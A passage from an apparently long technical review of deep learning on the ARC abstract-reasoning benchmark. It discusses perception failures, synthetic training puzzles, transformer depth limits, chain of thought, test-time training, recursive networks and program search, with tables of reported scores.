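| Mini-ARC, with smaller grids than ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO, sorting drawings into two groups | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE, working out which objects switch on a board | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |
| ACRE, with descriptions written by GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE by itself, so most of the gap between it and the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 disappeared once LLaVA-1.5 was given GPT-4o's descriptions. But ACRE repeats one simple kind of problem, so it doesn't represent ARC's variety of rules well.

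The researchers also read GPT-4o's explanations for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Result on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 13 |
| Failed at perception | 39 | 24 |
| Failed at reasoning | 5 | 13 |

From counts like these, Wang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of failures come from perception. But this method understates reasoning failures, because a puzzle that the model misreads counts as a perception failure even if the model would also have reasoned wrongly about it. With descriptions, 15 fewer puzzles failed at perception, but only seven more were solved and eight more failed at reasoning. GPT-4o solved half of the 26 puzzles it perceived correctly. If that rate held for the others, perfect perception would raise its score to about 50%, far above 8% but still low for a simplified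 version of ARC.

Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to perception, but writing the descriptions also let the model do more computation before answering, which may explain some of the gain.

### Failing on rules the network already knows

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test, which removed the need to adapt, in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*. For each of the 400 public training puzzles, they generated a million grid pairs that followed its rule, trained a separate vision transformer (a transformer that takes in an image piece by piece) on them, and tested it on new grids with the same rule. Chollet calls this local generalization, and by his account deep learning should be good at it. The networks solved 18% of the test grids on average and did extremely badly on about 90% of the puzzles.

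Many of the networks' answers were the wrong size. The networks received each grid as a flat sequence with filler at the end, which made it hard for them to identify where each row ended. When the researchers marked the edges of the grid and gave each cell a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, the average rose to 66%. It reached 75% when they added more information about position, including which object a cell belonged to.

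Unlike Chollet's argument, the perception account predicts that a network can fail on ARC grids even when it has trained on the rule. The perception account was right about these networks, but they had only three layers and had never trained on anything else, so we can't infer from the 18% how often GPT-4 failed for the same reason.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, applied the same idea to unfamiliar rules. They placed each grid on a larger canvas, at varying positions and magnifications, so that their network would learn to recognize the same object at any position or size. They also gave the network two-dimensional coordinates. Together, these visual features raised the score on ARC's public evaluation puzzles by 27.7 points, to 54.5%. The network had 18 million weights and trained only on ARC data. A combination of several networks scored 60.4%, almost exactly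 the human average of 60.2%.

All these scores depend on test-time training, which the design requires. When the network answers, it receives the test grid and a list of numbers that represents the puzzle's rule, but not the demonstrations. For a new puzzle those numbers start out random, so the network has no information about the rule until it trains on the demonstrations, which takes about 70 seconds per puzzle. In the study, better perception roughly doubled the score of a network that adapts, but we can't tell from this how much it would help one that doesn't.

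### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't guarantee that a model saw the puzzle as people do. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, returned to the easy ConceptARC puzzles with three reasoning models and asked for the rule in words as well as the output grid. They gave the puzzles once as digits and once as images. The models could run Python code in the tests below, and had one attempt per grid:

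| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People saw the tasks as images and got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. Given images but no Python, o3 got 5.6% right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in an image, and with Python they could compensate by using image-processing software. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy alone understated how often they had found the rule.

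When the puzzles were given as text, accuracy overstated the models' abstract reasoning. o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers couldn't classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent numbers in ascending order and take the second. This gave the right answer by chance, since the numbers that stand for the colours are arbitrary. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and shapes and objects less often.

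We would expect this if a puzzle's format affects which rules a model notices. It is weaker evidence about adaptation, because Claude's odd rule fits the demonstrations of that puzzle. Claude therefore did work something out from them, even if its rule would probably fail on another grid.

The text results also limit how much perception can explain. These models received grids as digits, much as GPT-4 had, and o3 matched people, so a model can overcome the handicap of that format by reasoning in writing. Showing GPT-4 pictures would not have fixed the problem either, since *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

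The same dispute has since arisen over ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that models run out of moves in its games mainly because they misread the screen, not because they plan badly. The researchers tried nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games. With their original format, which used 3,500 tokens (fragments of text) per screen, the model scored 3 of 28 points for understanding what was there. It mistook the gauge that counts moves for decoration. Two opening screens are a small sample, but this mistake could plausibly make a model lose a game whose rules it could otherwise have learned.

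### Too few puzzles to learn from

ARC's first version came with 400 public training puzzles, each with its own rule. If networks failed because they had too few training puzzles, adding more artificial ones should improve their answers, even without adapting the networks at test time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, tested this by writing Python programs for 100 of the training puzzles, and later for 160. Each program could carry out a puzzle's rule and generate new grids for it. A language model then mixed and altered the programs to make hundreds of thousands of puzzles with new rules. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict the output grids directly, and tested it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles with two attempts:

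| Artificial training puzzles | Puzzles solved without test-time training |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 13.5% to 15.3%, depending on which model wrote the puzzle descriptions |
| 200,000 | 19.3% |
| 400,000, from mixed sources | 29.1% |

The score rose to 35.3% when the model compared its candidate answers across several altered versions of each puzzle. A cheaper system, also without test-time training, scored 18% on the private set, well above the 11% that ARC Prize gave as the ceiling for static inference. The model used beam search, so a strict reading of "static inference" might exclude these results and Cole and Osman's, but its weights were frozen and it wrote no reasoning.

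The data account's prediction therefore held, at least up to 400,000 puzzles, although the larger sets also drew on more programs and more sources. In a separate test, Li, Hu and colleagues found that adding hand-written programs soon stopped helping, while generating more puzzles from the same programs continued to help. They suspect that a limited number of programs is enough to introduce the important concepts. If so, the extra puzzles mainly gave the model practice in using and combining those concepts. This fits the function-fitting experiments, where networks needed practice in combining waves.

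More examples of the same rule help much less if the network reads grids badly. For example, the vision transformers failed after training on a million examples each. Training on ARC puzzles didn't always help much either. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025), it raised language models' accuracy, but only to below 10%.

Chollet could accept all of this. He also expects scores to rise with more training puzzles, because the test rules then become more familiar. The two accounts differ over whether the model has learned a general way to work out rules or has stored more of them. We can't tell which is true from the scores without separately measuring how familiar the test rules are.

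One pattern in the results suggests that familiarity matters. The models did better than people on the 20% of puzzles that people found hardest, and worse on the 20% that people found easiest. Li, Hu and colleagues suggest that some rules are hard for people but simple to write in Python, and so easy for models to learn from a training set of Python programs. People also have knowledge that was missing from those programs.

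Researchers also disagree about whether too little data excuses a low score. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by experience, so a network that needs 400,000 training puzzles to solve a few more gets little credit. Li, Hu and colleagues reply that their real training data was the 160 programs, and they compare the generated puzzles to practice in a dream. This leaves out the experience of the language models that wrote the puzzles, and of Llama, which had already trained on a great deal of text and code.

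### How much can one pass compute?

A transformer with 50 layers does 50 rounds of calculation on every puzzle, however hard the puzzle is. It can do many calculations in parallel within a round, but if each step needs the result of the previous one, all the steps have to fit into those 50 rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are on is at least, or at most, some fixed value. They proved that a circuit of this kind with a fixed number of layers can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, as long as the number of bits used for each of the transformer's internal values grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates form a class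 called TC⁰.

Such a circuit can easily count the cells of each colour. It can also easily apply the toy puzzle's rule, because each output cell depends on just one input cell, so the network can fill them all in at once. But another puzzle might require checking whether an unbroken corridor joins two red cells. The obvious method is to follow the corridor one cell at a time, with each step starting where the last one ended. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this kind of problem at every size, if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true.

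However, ARC grids are at most 30 by 30, so no corridor can have more than 900 cells, and there is a faster method than following it one cell at a time. Once a network has found which cells are within eight steps of each other, it can join pairs of those paths to find which are within 16 steps, then 32, and so on. Starting from single steps, ten doublings reach 1,024 steps, enough for any ARC grid. Each doubling may take several layers, and the network needs room to keep track of all the pairs, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem therefore doesn't rule out solving an ARC maze in one pass, and they say that its limit applies only to large enough inputs.

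A network might still fail to learn such a method. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which transformers trained to search graphs learned to merge paths, but their method failed on larger graphs. However, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) notes that a problem that requires many steps in the worst case can still have a shortcut in most cases in practice.

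### Why writing steps down helps

Given a long enough list of instructions for rearranging five cups, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't work out the final order in one pass. But it can write down the order after each instruction, so that each pass only has to apply one instruction to the latest order. The total number of rounds of computation then grows with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

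How much this adds depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the cups problem. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include most everyday computing tasks. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

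If a shortage of serial steps explains the failures on ARC, written reasoning should also help with familiar kinds of problem that take many steps, and it does. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion weights scored 20.6% on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to answer directly. In the paper's own tests, written steps helped only on problems thought to be inherently serial.

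The same account predicts that direct answers should succeed on new rules that take few steps, but they often fail. ConceptARC's rules are short, such as keeping only the lines that share an orientation, yet GPT-4 averaged 19% on these puzzles. Finding a rule may take more steps than applying it, but those steps don't necessarily have to happen in sequence. A large enough network could in principle test all 9,409 two-step programs from the earlier example in parallel.

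Experiments with small networks support the same conclusion. After test-time training, the ten-layer network built by Hu and colleagues solved 35.9% of the public evaluation puzzles in a single pass, with one attempt and no voting. So ten layers are enough to apply the rule in at least a third of those puzzles. The network found the rule during test-time training, which is itself a long series of steps. A wider, 20-layer version did slightly worse than the ten-layer one in the full test, probably because it fitted its training data too closely.

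Other small networks apply the same layers over and over. Hu and colleagues list scores for two of them, 40.3% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and 44.6% for the Tiny Recursive Model. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) attribute much of the success of such models to the repetition. But the repetition can't be essential, because Hu and colleagues' network scored 54.5% without it. All three systems also trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations.

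Written reasoning makes the computation account especially hard to separate from Chollet's. It gives a model more steps to calculate with and lets it try out rules for the puzzle, so under either account, it should raise ARC scores. But it also helped with school mathematics, where the model had trained on the same kind of problem. Some of its benefit on ARC is therefore probably due to the extra steps, and would be there even if the rules were familiar.

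## What happens when a network's weights are updated on the test puzzle?

To measure the effect of test-time training, researchers test a network on a puzzle with its weights frozen, then test it again after training it briefly on the puzzle's demonstrations. Every solver sees these demonstrations, and the training never uses the hidden answer. If the score rises a lot, the frozen network lacked something it could learn in a few minutes of gradient descent.

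Jack Cole's team was the first to make the method work on ARC and won a 2023 contest with an early version. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of it.

### Turning one puzzle into hundreds

Akyürek and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3, in versions with one, three and eight billion weights. They first trained it on artificial ARC puzzles. Some came from programs that generate new grids for the 400 public training puzzles, and others from 6,426 programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. This stage used no test puzzles, so the network's score after it is the score without adaptation.

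The researchers make training puzzles from the test puzzle's demonstrations. They hold out each demonstration in turn as the test and keep the others as demonstrations. Since they know the held-out output, they can measure the network's error on it. The toy puzzle has three demonstrations, so it gives three smaller puzzles with two demonstrations each.

The smaller puzzle that holds out the third demonstration shows what a network could learn this way. The first two demonstrations fit both "blue turns red" and "the most common colour turns red". A network that favours the second rule will predict

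```
1 0 2 2
0 0 0 2
```

when the third output is really

```
2 0 3 3
0 0 0 3
```

All four coloured cells are wrong, so gradient descent shifts the weights away from that interpretation. The same mistake would have led to a wrong answer on the real test grid, where green is again the most common colour.

Three puzzles are too few to train on, so the researchers make more from them. The two remaining demonstrations in each can come in either order, which makes six puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues list 20 ways to transform the grids, including rotations, flips, shifts and enlargements. Counting the untransformed version, that makes 6 × 21 = 126 puzzles. They also shuffle the colours. The toy puzzle uses four of the ten colours, including black, and there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to reassign them, so the total is 635,040. The researchers use at most 250 of these for each test puzzle.

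The rule differs between variants. If every grid in the toy puzzle is rotated by 90 degrees, mirroring left to right becomes mirroring top to bottom. If the colours are swapped, "blue turns red" might become "yellow turns grey". So the network can't succeed by memorising "mirror left to right and turn blue to red". It has to learn that the rule mirrors the grid along some axis and replaces one colour with another, and work out the axis and colours from the demonstrations in its prompt. This is close to Lake and Baroni's training on tasks that keep changing, except that here all the tasks derive from one puzzle.

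The loss adds up the errors on every output grid after the first:

L = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ), for k = 2, …, K

Here xₖ and yₖ are the k-th input and output grids, P is the probability the network gives to the correct output, and the held-out pair comes last, at k = K. The first output doesn't count because the network has not yet seen an example of the rule.

Akyürek and colleagues don't change the original weights directly. They train a small add-on for each puzzle, known as a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the network's grids of weights, the adapted network uses

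W + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scale, B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. A grid with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. At the width of 128 that the researchers chose, B and A have about one million between them, which makes training cheaper. The training program goes through the puzzle's examples twice, and the next puzzle gets a new adapter.

Finally, the system votes over rotated and flipped versions of the test puzzle, as Cole and Osman's does, and also varies the order of the demonstrations. It picks the three most frequent answers for each transformation and submits the two most frequent of those. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one data-centre graphics processor, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle.

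### Which steps matter

To find out how much each step contributed, Akyürek and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They used the one-billion-weight model and 80 of the public evaluation puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Error measured only on the held-out output | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
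| Single input-output pairs, with no demonstrations in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other transformations | 13 |

(The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but the drops it reports only add up if they are numbers of puzzles.)

The transformations mattered most. Training on single pairs also did much worse, probably because the network then has no way to work out a particular variant's axis or colours.

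A single shared adapter, trained on the demonstrations of many puzzles together, accounted for 17 of the 24 extra puzzles. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the gain comes from fitting the network to each puzzle. The adapter may have adapted to all the puzzles at once, but it may also have given the network practice with evaluation puzzles in general, which are harder than the training puzzles. Researchers could check whether general practice explains the gain by training the adapter on every evaluation puzzle except the one they are about to test.

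The eight-billion-weight model's score on all 400 public evaluation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. That comparison overstates the effect of changing the weights, because the higher figure also includes voting. A similar comparison in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by the developer N8Programs, also overstates the effect. In that case, a network with only 50 million weights went from 9.0% to 47.75%.

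Cole and Osman measured the effects of voting and test-time training separately on the private puzzles. Voting raised their fully trained LongT5 from 5% to 13%, and adding test-time training raised it to 39%. Weight updates therefore contributed 26 of the 34 points gained, which is clearly the larger share even allowing for the small test of 100 puzzles.

A good score with frozen weights didn't guarantee a good score after adaptation. Cole and Osman's larger LongT5, trained on about a tenth of the data, led the fully trained one by five points before test-time training but trailed it by 13 afterwards. The two-hour limit handicaps larger models because they take longer to train, but the small LongT5, also trained on a tenth of the data, gained less than the fully trained one too. Cole and Osman infer that practice on ARC-like puzzles prepares a network to adapt. Akyürek and colleagues also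 found that networks trained on different mixtures of artificial puzzles scored about the same when frozen but very differently after test-time training. Their one-billion and three-billion-parameter models scored about the same after test-time training.

These results don't prove that the weight updates taught the network the rule. Cole and Osman point out that a network may find the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and practice on the puzzle can make its answers more precise. They also think test-time training helps when a network misreads a puzzle. In their example, the answer is the colour of the one line that crosses no other, but a solver might first guess that it is the colour of the thinnest line. Once the network has processed the grids with the wrong idea, it may have discarded details it needs, and training lets it process them again from the start. Both explanations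 are plausible, but nobody in these studies counted how many of the frozen network's failures were near misses, so we can't say how much of the gain came from better understanding rather than fewer small errors.

Test-time training made direct prediction more like program search in which puzzles it solved. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their method to the Llama network that Li, Hu and colleagues had trained, the network scored 53.0%, up from 39.3% under a simpler form of test-time training. It also solved 73.5% of the puzzles that a program-writing model could solve, up from 42.2%. So some of the difference between direct prediction and program search was due to how well the network adapted.

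### Contest results

Test-time training produced the top scores on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in the 2024 contest. Cole's team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% (Cole and Osman give 58% as its best score that year), and a team called the ARChitects reached 53.5%. The record in the middle of the year had been 34%. The ARChitects took first prize because MindsAI chose not to publish its code.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these systems. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that the methods of 2024 scored in the low single digits on it when it came out. The best entry in the 2025 contest, from NVIDIA's NVARC team, scored 24.03% on the private set at about 20 cents per puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. According to the report on that contest by Chollet and colleagues, all three used test-time training or a related way of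 refining answers.

NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and used a language model with four billion weights. NVIDIA attributes NVARC's success to artificial puzzles, test-time training and careful engineering. Since the team changed several things at once, we can't tell from the 24% score how much the weight updates contributed. But in 2025, test-time training within the contest's limits on computation was not enough to get near human performance on these puzzles, which people solve in 75% of attempts.

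### Starting from random weights

The networks above had all trained on text, on thousands of artificial puzzles, or on both, so test-time training might only help them fetch what they had already stored, as the "memorize, fetch, apply" view would suggest. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, is a useful test of this because it starts with nothing stored. It has only 76,000 weights, which start from random values for each puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone.

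CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. The length to minimise is roughly

bits to specify the network and its internal code + bits to correct its errors on the known grids

Listing the toy puzzle's three output grids cell by cell would take 26 × log₂10, or about 86 bits. A network that encodes the rule can produce all three from the inputs without corrections, so encoding the rule shortens the description as long as it takes fewer than 86 bits. The test output is unknown and needs no corrections, so whatever the network produces for it becomes the answer. Trying every short program would take far too long, so Liao and Gu instead wrote a loss function that estimates the description's length and used gradient descent to reduce it.

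CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Its ARC-AGI-1 score nearly matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21%, though CompressARC had two attempts and Claude had one. Liao and Gu conclude that compression at test time is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Solving one puzzle in five is weak support for the word "intelligent", but it does show that gradient descent can sometimes find a new rule from about three examples without any learned functions to recombine. In 2017 Chollet had thought networks needed examples that densely cover the space of inputs.

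The network starts with some knowledge that its designers built in. For example, its structure treats all colours alike and all directions alike until the puzzle gives a reason to distinguish them.

### Two recursive networks

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted much attention in June 2025. Sapient, the Singapore laboratory that made it, reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million weights. HRM has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, which Sapient compared to processes in the brain. The two parts take turns updating an internal state until they produce an answer. If the network predicts that the answer needs more work, an outer loop feeds the answer back in for another round.

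ARC Prize tested HRM on the semi-private sets and measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that the two-part design made little difference, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points. The outer loop mattered more, as adding one round of revision raised the score by 13 points and going from one round to eight doubled it.

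Most of this benefit came from revising during training, which produced better weights. A network trained with up to 16 rounds of revision, but limited to one at test time, still beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points. So the network needs far fewer rounds at test time than in training.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplifies HRM to one small network that revises its answer up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM, with 7 million weights, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It outscored some much larger language models of 2025, but it can only do puzzles of this kind and isn't suited to open-ended or text-based tasks, according to The Decoder's *Tiny AI model outperforms o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ARC-AGI benchmark*.

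### Puzzle identifiers

Like the vision network built by Hu and colleagues, HRM doesn't receive a puzzle's demonstrations as input when it answers, so it can learn the rule only by training on them. Its input is the test grid and an identifier, which labels the puzzle and the rotation or recolouring applied to it. Each identifier points to a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. TRM works the same way.

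This means there is no frozen HRM to compare with the adapted one. Once HRM has trained on the demonstrations, it needs only local generalization, in Chollet's sense, to solve the test grid. Test-time training of this kind is therefore consistent with his view that networks handle only familiar tasks, because it makes the task familiar before the network answers. Surprisingly, it needs only a few real examples to do this.

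HRM trained on the demonstrations of 960 puzzles at once: the 400 evaluation puzzles, the 400 training puzzles and 160 from ConceptARC. When ARC Prize trained it on only the evaluation puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from memorising solutions to the specific puzzles in the test, and that the network learns little from one puzzle that helps with another. But HRM still trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles together, so training on some could have helped it solve others. ARC Prize had no time to train on each puzzle separately, but guessed that HRM would score about the same as CompressARC if trained that way.

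A developer who goes by the name mvakde has since run that experiment on a different network. mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer with no loop, which trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Here are its scores on the public evaluation puzzles:

| Version of mvakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| All puzzles together | 44% |
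| Each puzzle separately | 20% |
| No embedding for each puzzle | 24% |
| Cell positions given in one dimension instead of three | 24% |

Training on each puzzle separately gave 20%, the same as CompressARC and close to ARC Prize's guess. That is less than half the score from training on the puzzles together, so in this network at least, training on other puzzles helped a lot. ARC Prize probably underestimated this effect because its own experiment left 400 puzzles in the training set.

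Repeated revision can't be essential to these scores, since mvakde's network matched TRM without a loop. The embeddings and information about position matter much more. The importance of position supports the evidence from vision transformers that networks do badly on ARC when they can't tell where cells are. More layers and a more modern design also helped, since an earlier version in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* had half as many layers and scored 27.5%.

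The embeddings also make these networks larger than their reported weight counts suggest. With 960 puzzles in up to 1,000 variants each, HRM's table could have nearly a million entries. Even at a hundred numbers per entry, that would be almost 100 million weights. mvakde makes the same criticism of TRM, whose reported 7 million weights exclude more than 100 million in the embeddings, and argues that such a large table makes the model more like a lookup table.

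### Do the updates only select a stored rule?

McGovern's experiments with TRM come closest to testing the lookup idea. Training TRM from scratch took 48 hours on four powerful processors, about 32 times the computation the 2025 contest allowed. McGovern therefore trained it on public puzzles beforehand, then continued training it on the contest puzzles' demonstrations. The new puzzles had new identifiers, so their embeddings started untrained.

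McGovern took a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, training only the new embeddings and leaving everything else frozen. It scored close to zero. Training the embeddings should have been enough if the rest of the network already contained the operations it needed and an embedding only selected among them. Updating all the weights worked best, and small adapters did worse. In the contest, a network with full updates scored 6.67%.

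For TRM, this is good evidence that adapting involves more than choosing a stored procedure. But the network had trained on fewer than a thousand puzzles with easier rules, so it may not have learned the right operations. A large language model has far more operations to choose from, and Akyürek and colleagues' adapters produced a large gain while changing the model only slightly. So small networks seem to build much of their solution during test-time training, while larger ones may mostly rearrange what they have already learned. That would fit Chollet and colleagues' description of test-time training as recombining learned functions, although no experiment here shows it directly.

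### Did deep learning fail, or only the frozen network?

Cole and Osman conclude that the low scores reflect a way of using deep learning more than deep learning itself, which researchers had blamed. They define deep learning as a network and an optimizer, the program that adjusts the network's weights. Good abstractions come from the two working together. Freezing the weights before the test removes the optimizer just when the system meets something new.

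Under Chollet's own definitions, a frozen network is only the product of an intelligent system, which supports much of this. Cole and Osman's result goes against his broader claims about what deep learning can do, but it is consistent with his claim that static inference is the weak point.

One objection to giving deep learning the credit is that people supplied much of the knowledge. Someone had to know that an ARC puzzle remains valid when all its grids are rotated or recoloured in the same way. Without these transformations, Akyürek and colleagues' small model solved 13 puzzles instead of 29. People also designed the artificial puzzles. Cole and Osman generated some of theirs from grid operations inspired by icecuber's, and trained their network to name the operations as well as predict the grid. Part of the knowledge in icecuber's human-written search program therefore reached the network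 through its training data. Under Chollet's formula, a given score counts for less when people have supplied knowledge in these ways.

Cole and Osman accept that training on ARC-like puzzles is indispensable. They say it teaches the network basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, and habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every demonstration. They argue that program search needs at least as much human guidance, because its programmers write those habits in by hand. That is a fair reply to advocates of program search, but it doesn't show that the network would have found the habits on its own.

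Some of this help is also within the rules, because ARC assumes that solvers know elementary geometry. Teaching a network about rotations and reflections gives it knowledge that people already have. Training on thousands of artificial puzzles is harder to justify this way, since people solve ARC puzzles without practising on similar ones. mvakde, who used no artificial puzzles, considers even the rotations and recolourings a kind of cheating and regrets using them.

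Networks can still solve some puzzles without this help. CompressARC reached 20% without training on any other puzzle, and mvakde's network reached 44% without artificial ones. Akyürek and colleagues scored higher after test-time training when they removed the puzzles that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. More practice material doesn't reliably help the recursive networks either. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports that extra generated examples and longer training raised TRM from about 8% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But when McGovern, of the same company, entered a network with more data and longer training in the contest, it scored 4.25%, while the simpler version scored 6.67%.

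Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mainly verbal tasks. They gave Llama no special training beforehand and had no rotations or recolourings to use. With ten examples of each task in the prompt, the frozen model scored 50.5%, and after training on those examples it scored 57.8%. So the method can work without knowledge of ARC, but the gain was much smaller than on ARC. Tasks with strict patterns, such as closing brackets in the right order, improved most. On evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The shortage of serial steps may explain the drop, because changing the weights doesn't add layers to a single pass.

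The objection therefore explains part of why the scores are high, but not the whole difference between frozen and adapted networks. Cole and Osman's LongT5 had been trained on the same artificial puzzles when it scored 13% and when it scored 39%, and voting had already used the rotations and flips. The 26-point gain required further training on the test puzzles themselves. Freezing the weights held these particular networks back, but that doesn't mean every frozen network must fail or that updating weights is the only remedy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reported 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with agents that write programs and test them.

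## Do program search and written reasoning let a frozen network adapt?

A system can also adapt to a puzzle without changing its weights, by trying rules until one fits. In some systems, the network suggests rules and ordinary software tests them. In reasoning models, the network can do both in the text it writes. The network's share of this work matters because, under the strong reading, no network with fixed weights can solve a new task.

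### Thousands of programs for each puzzle

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o solve ARC puzzles by writing Python. The model saw each puzzle as pictures and as text, together with hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. It reasoned about the rule, then wrote a program to carry it out. A correct program for the toy puzzle could be this short:

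```
def transform(grid):
    return [[2 if cell == 1 else cell for cell in reversed(row)]
            for row in grid]
```

The program reverses each row and replaces 1 (blue) with 2 (red). Software runs it on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the real outputs. A program that recolours the most common colour would pass the toy puzzle's first two demonstrations but fail the third.

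GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. The software picked the 12 most promising failures and showed GPT-4o what they had produced, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 attempts at fixing them. The programs that reproduced every demonstration then voted on the test grid, and the system submitted the three most popular answers. Greenblatt tested several versions on 100 public evaluation puzzles:

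| Version | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, which also lists the cells that change | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, then revision | about 8,000 | 50% |

The final score was 48% with two attempts instead of three. Revising programs helped far more than generating the same number of new ones would have. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revision would take 100,000 programs, even with the best prompt.

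Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. To see what this implies, suppose that GPT-4o has a chance p of writing a correct program each time it tries. The chance of at least one correct program in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is one in 1,000, then 1,024 tries will succeed 64% of the time and 2,048 tries 87% of the time. Doubling the number of tries therefore helps most with puzzles where p is close to 1/k, and does little for much easier puzzles, which the system has already solved, or for much harder ones. A steady gain from each doubling means that the puzzles vary widely in difficulty for GPT-4o, with about as many where p is near one in 10,000 as near one in 1,000. It also means that further gains require many more programs. Greenblatt estimates that reaching 70% would take about two million per puzzle.

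ARC Prize tested a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle. It scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o answering directly. Li, Hu and colleagues list the program-writing version's score on the public evaluation puzzles as 42%. GPT-4o may have seen the public puzzles in training, but this can't have helped much, because the two scores are so close. Icecuber's hand-built search, by contrast, scored less than half as high on the semi-private set as on the public one.

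### How much of this is the network's work?

Greenblatt argues that these results force people to give up one of three claims: that solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one, that choosing among a few thousand programs isn't learning, or that language models never learn at run time. Greenblatt gives up the third claim.

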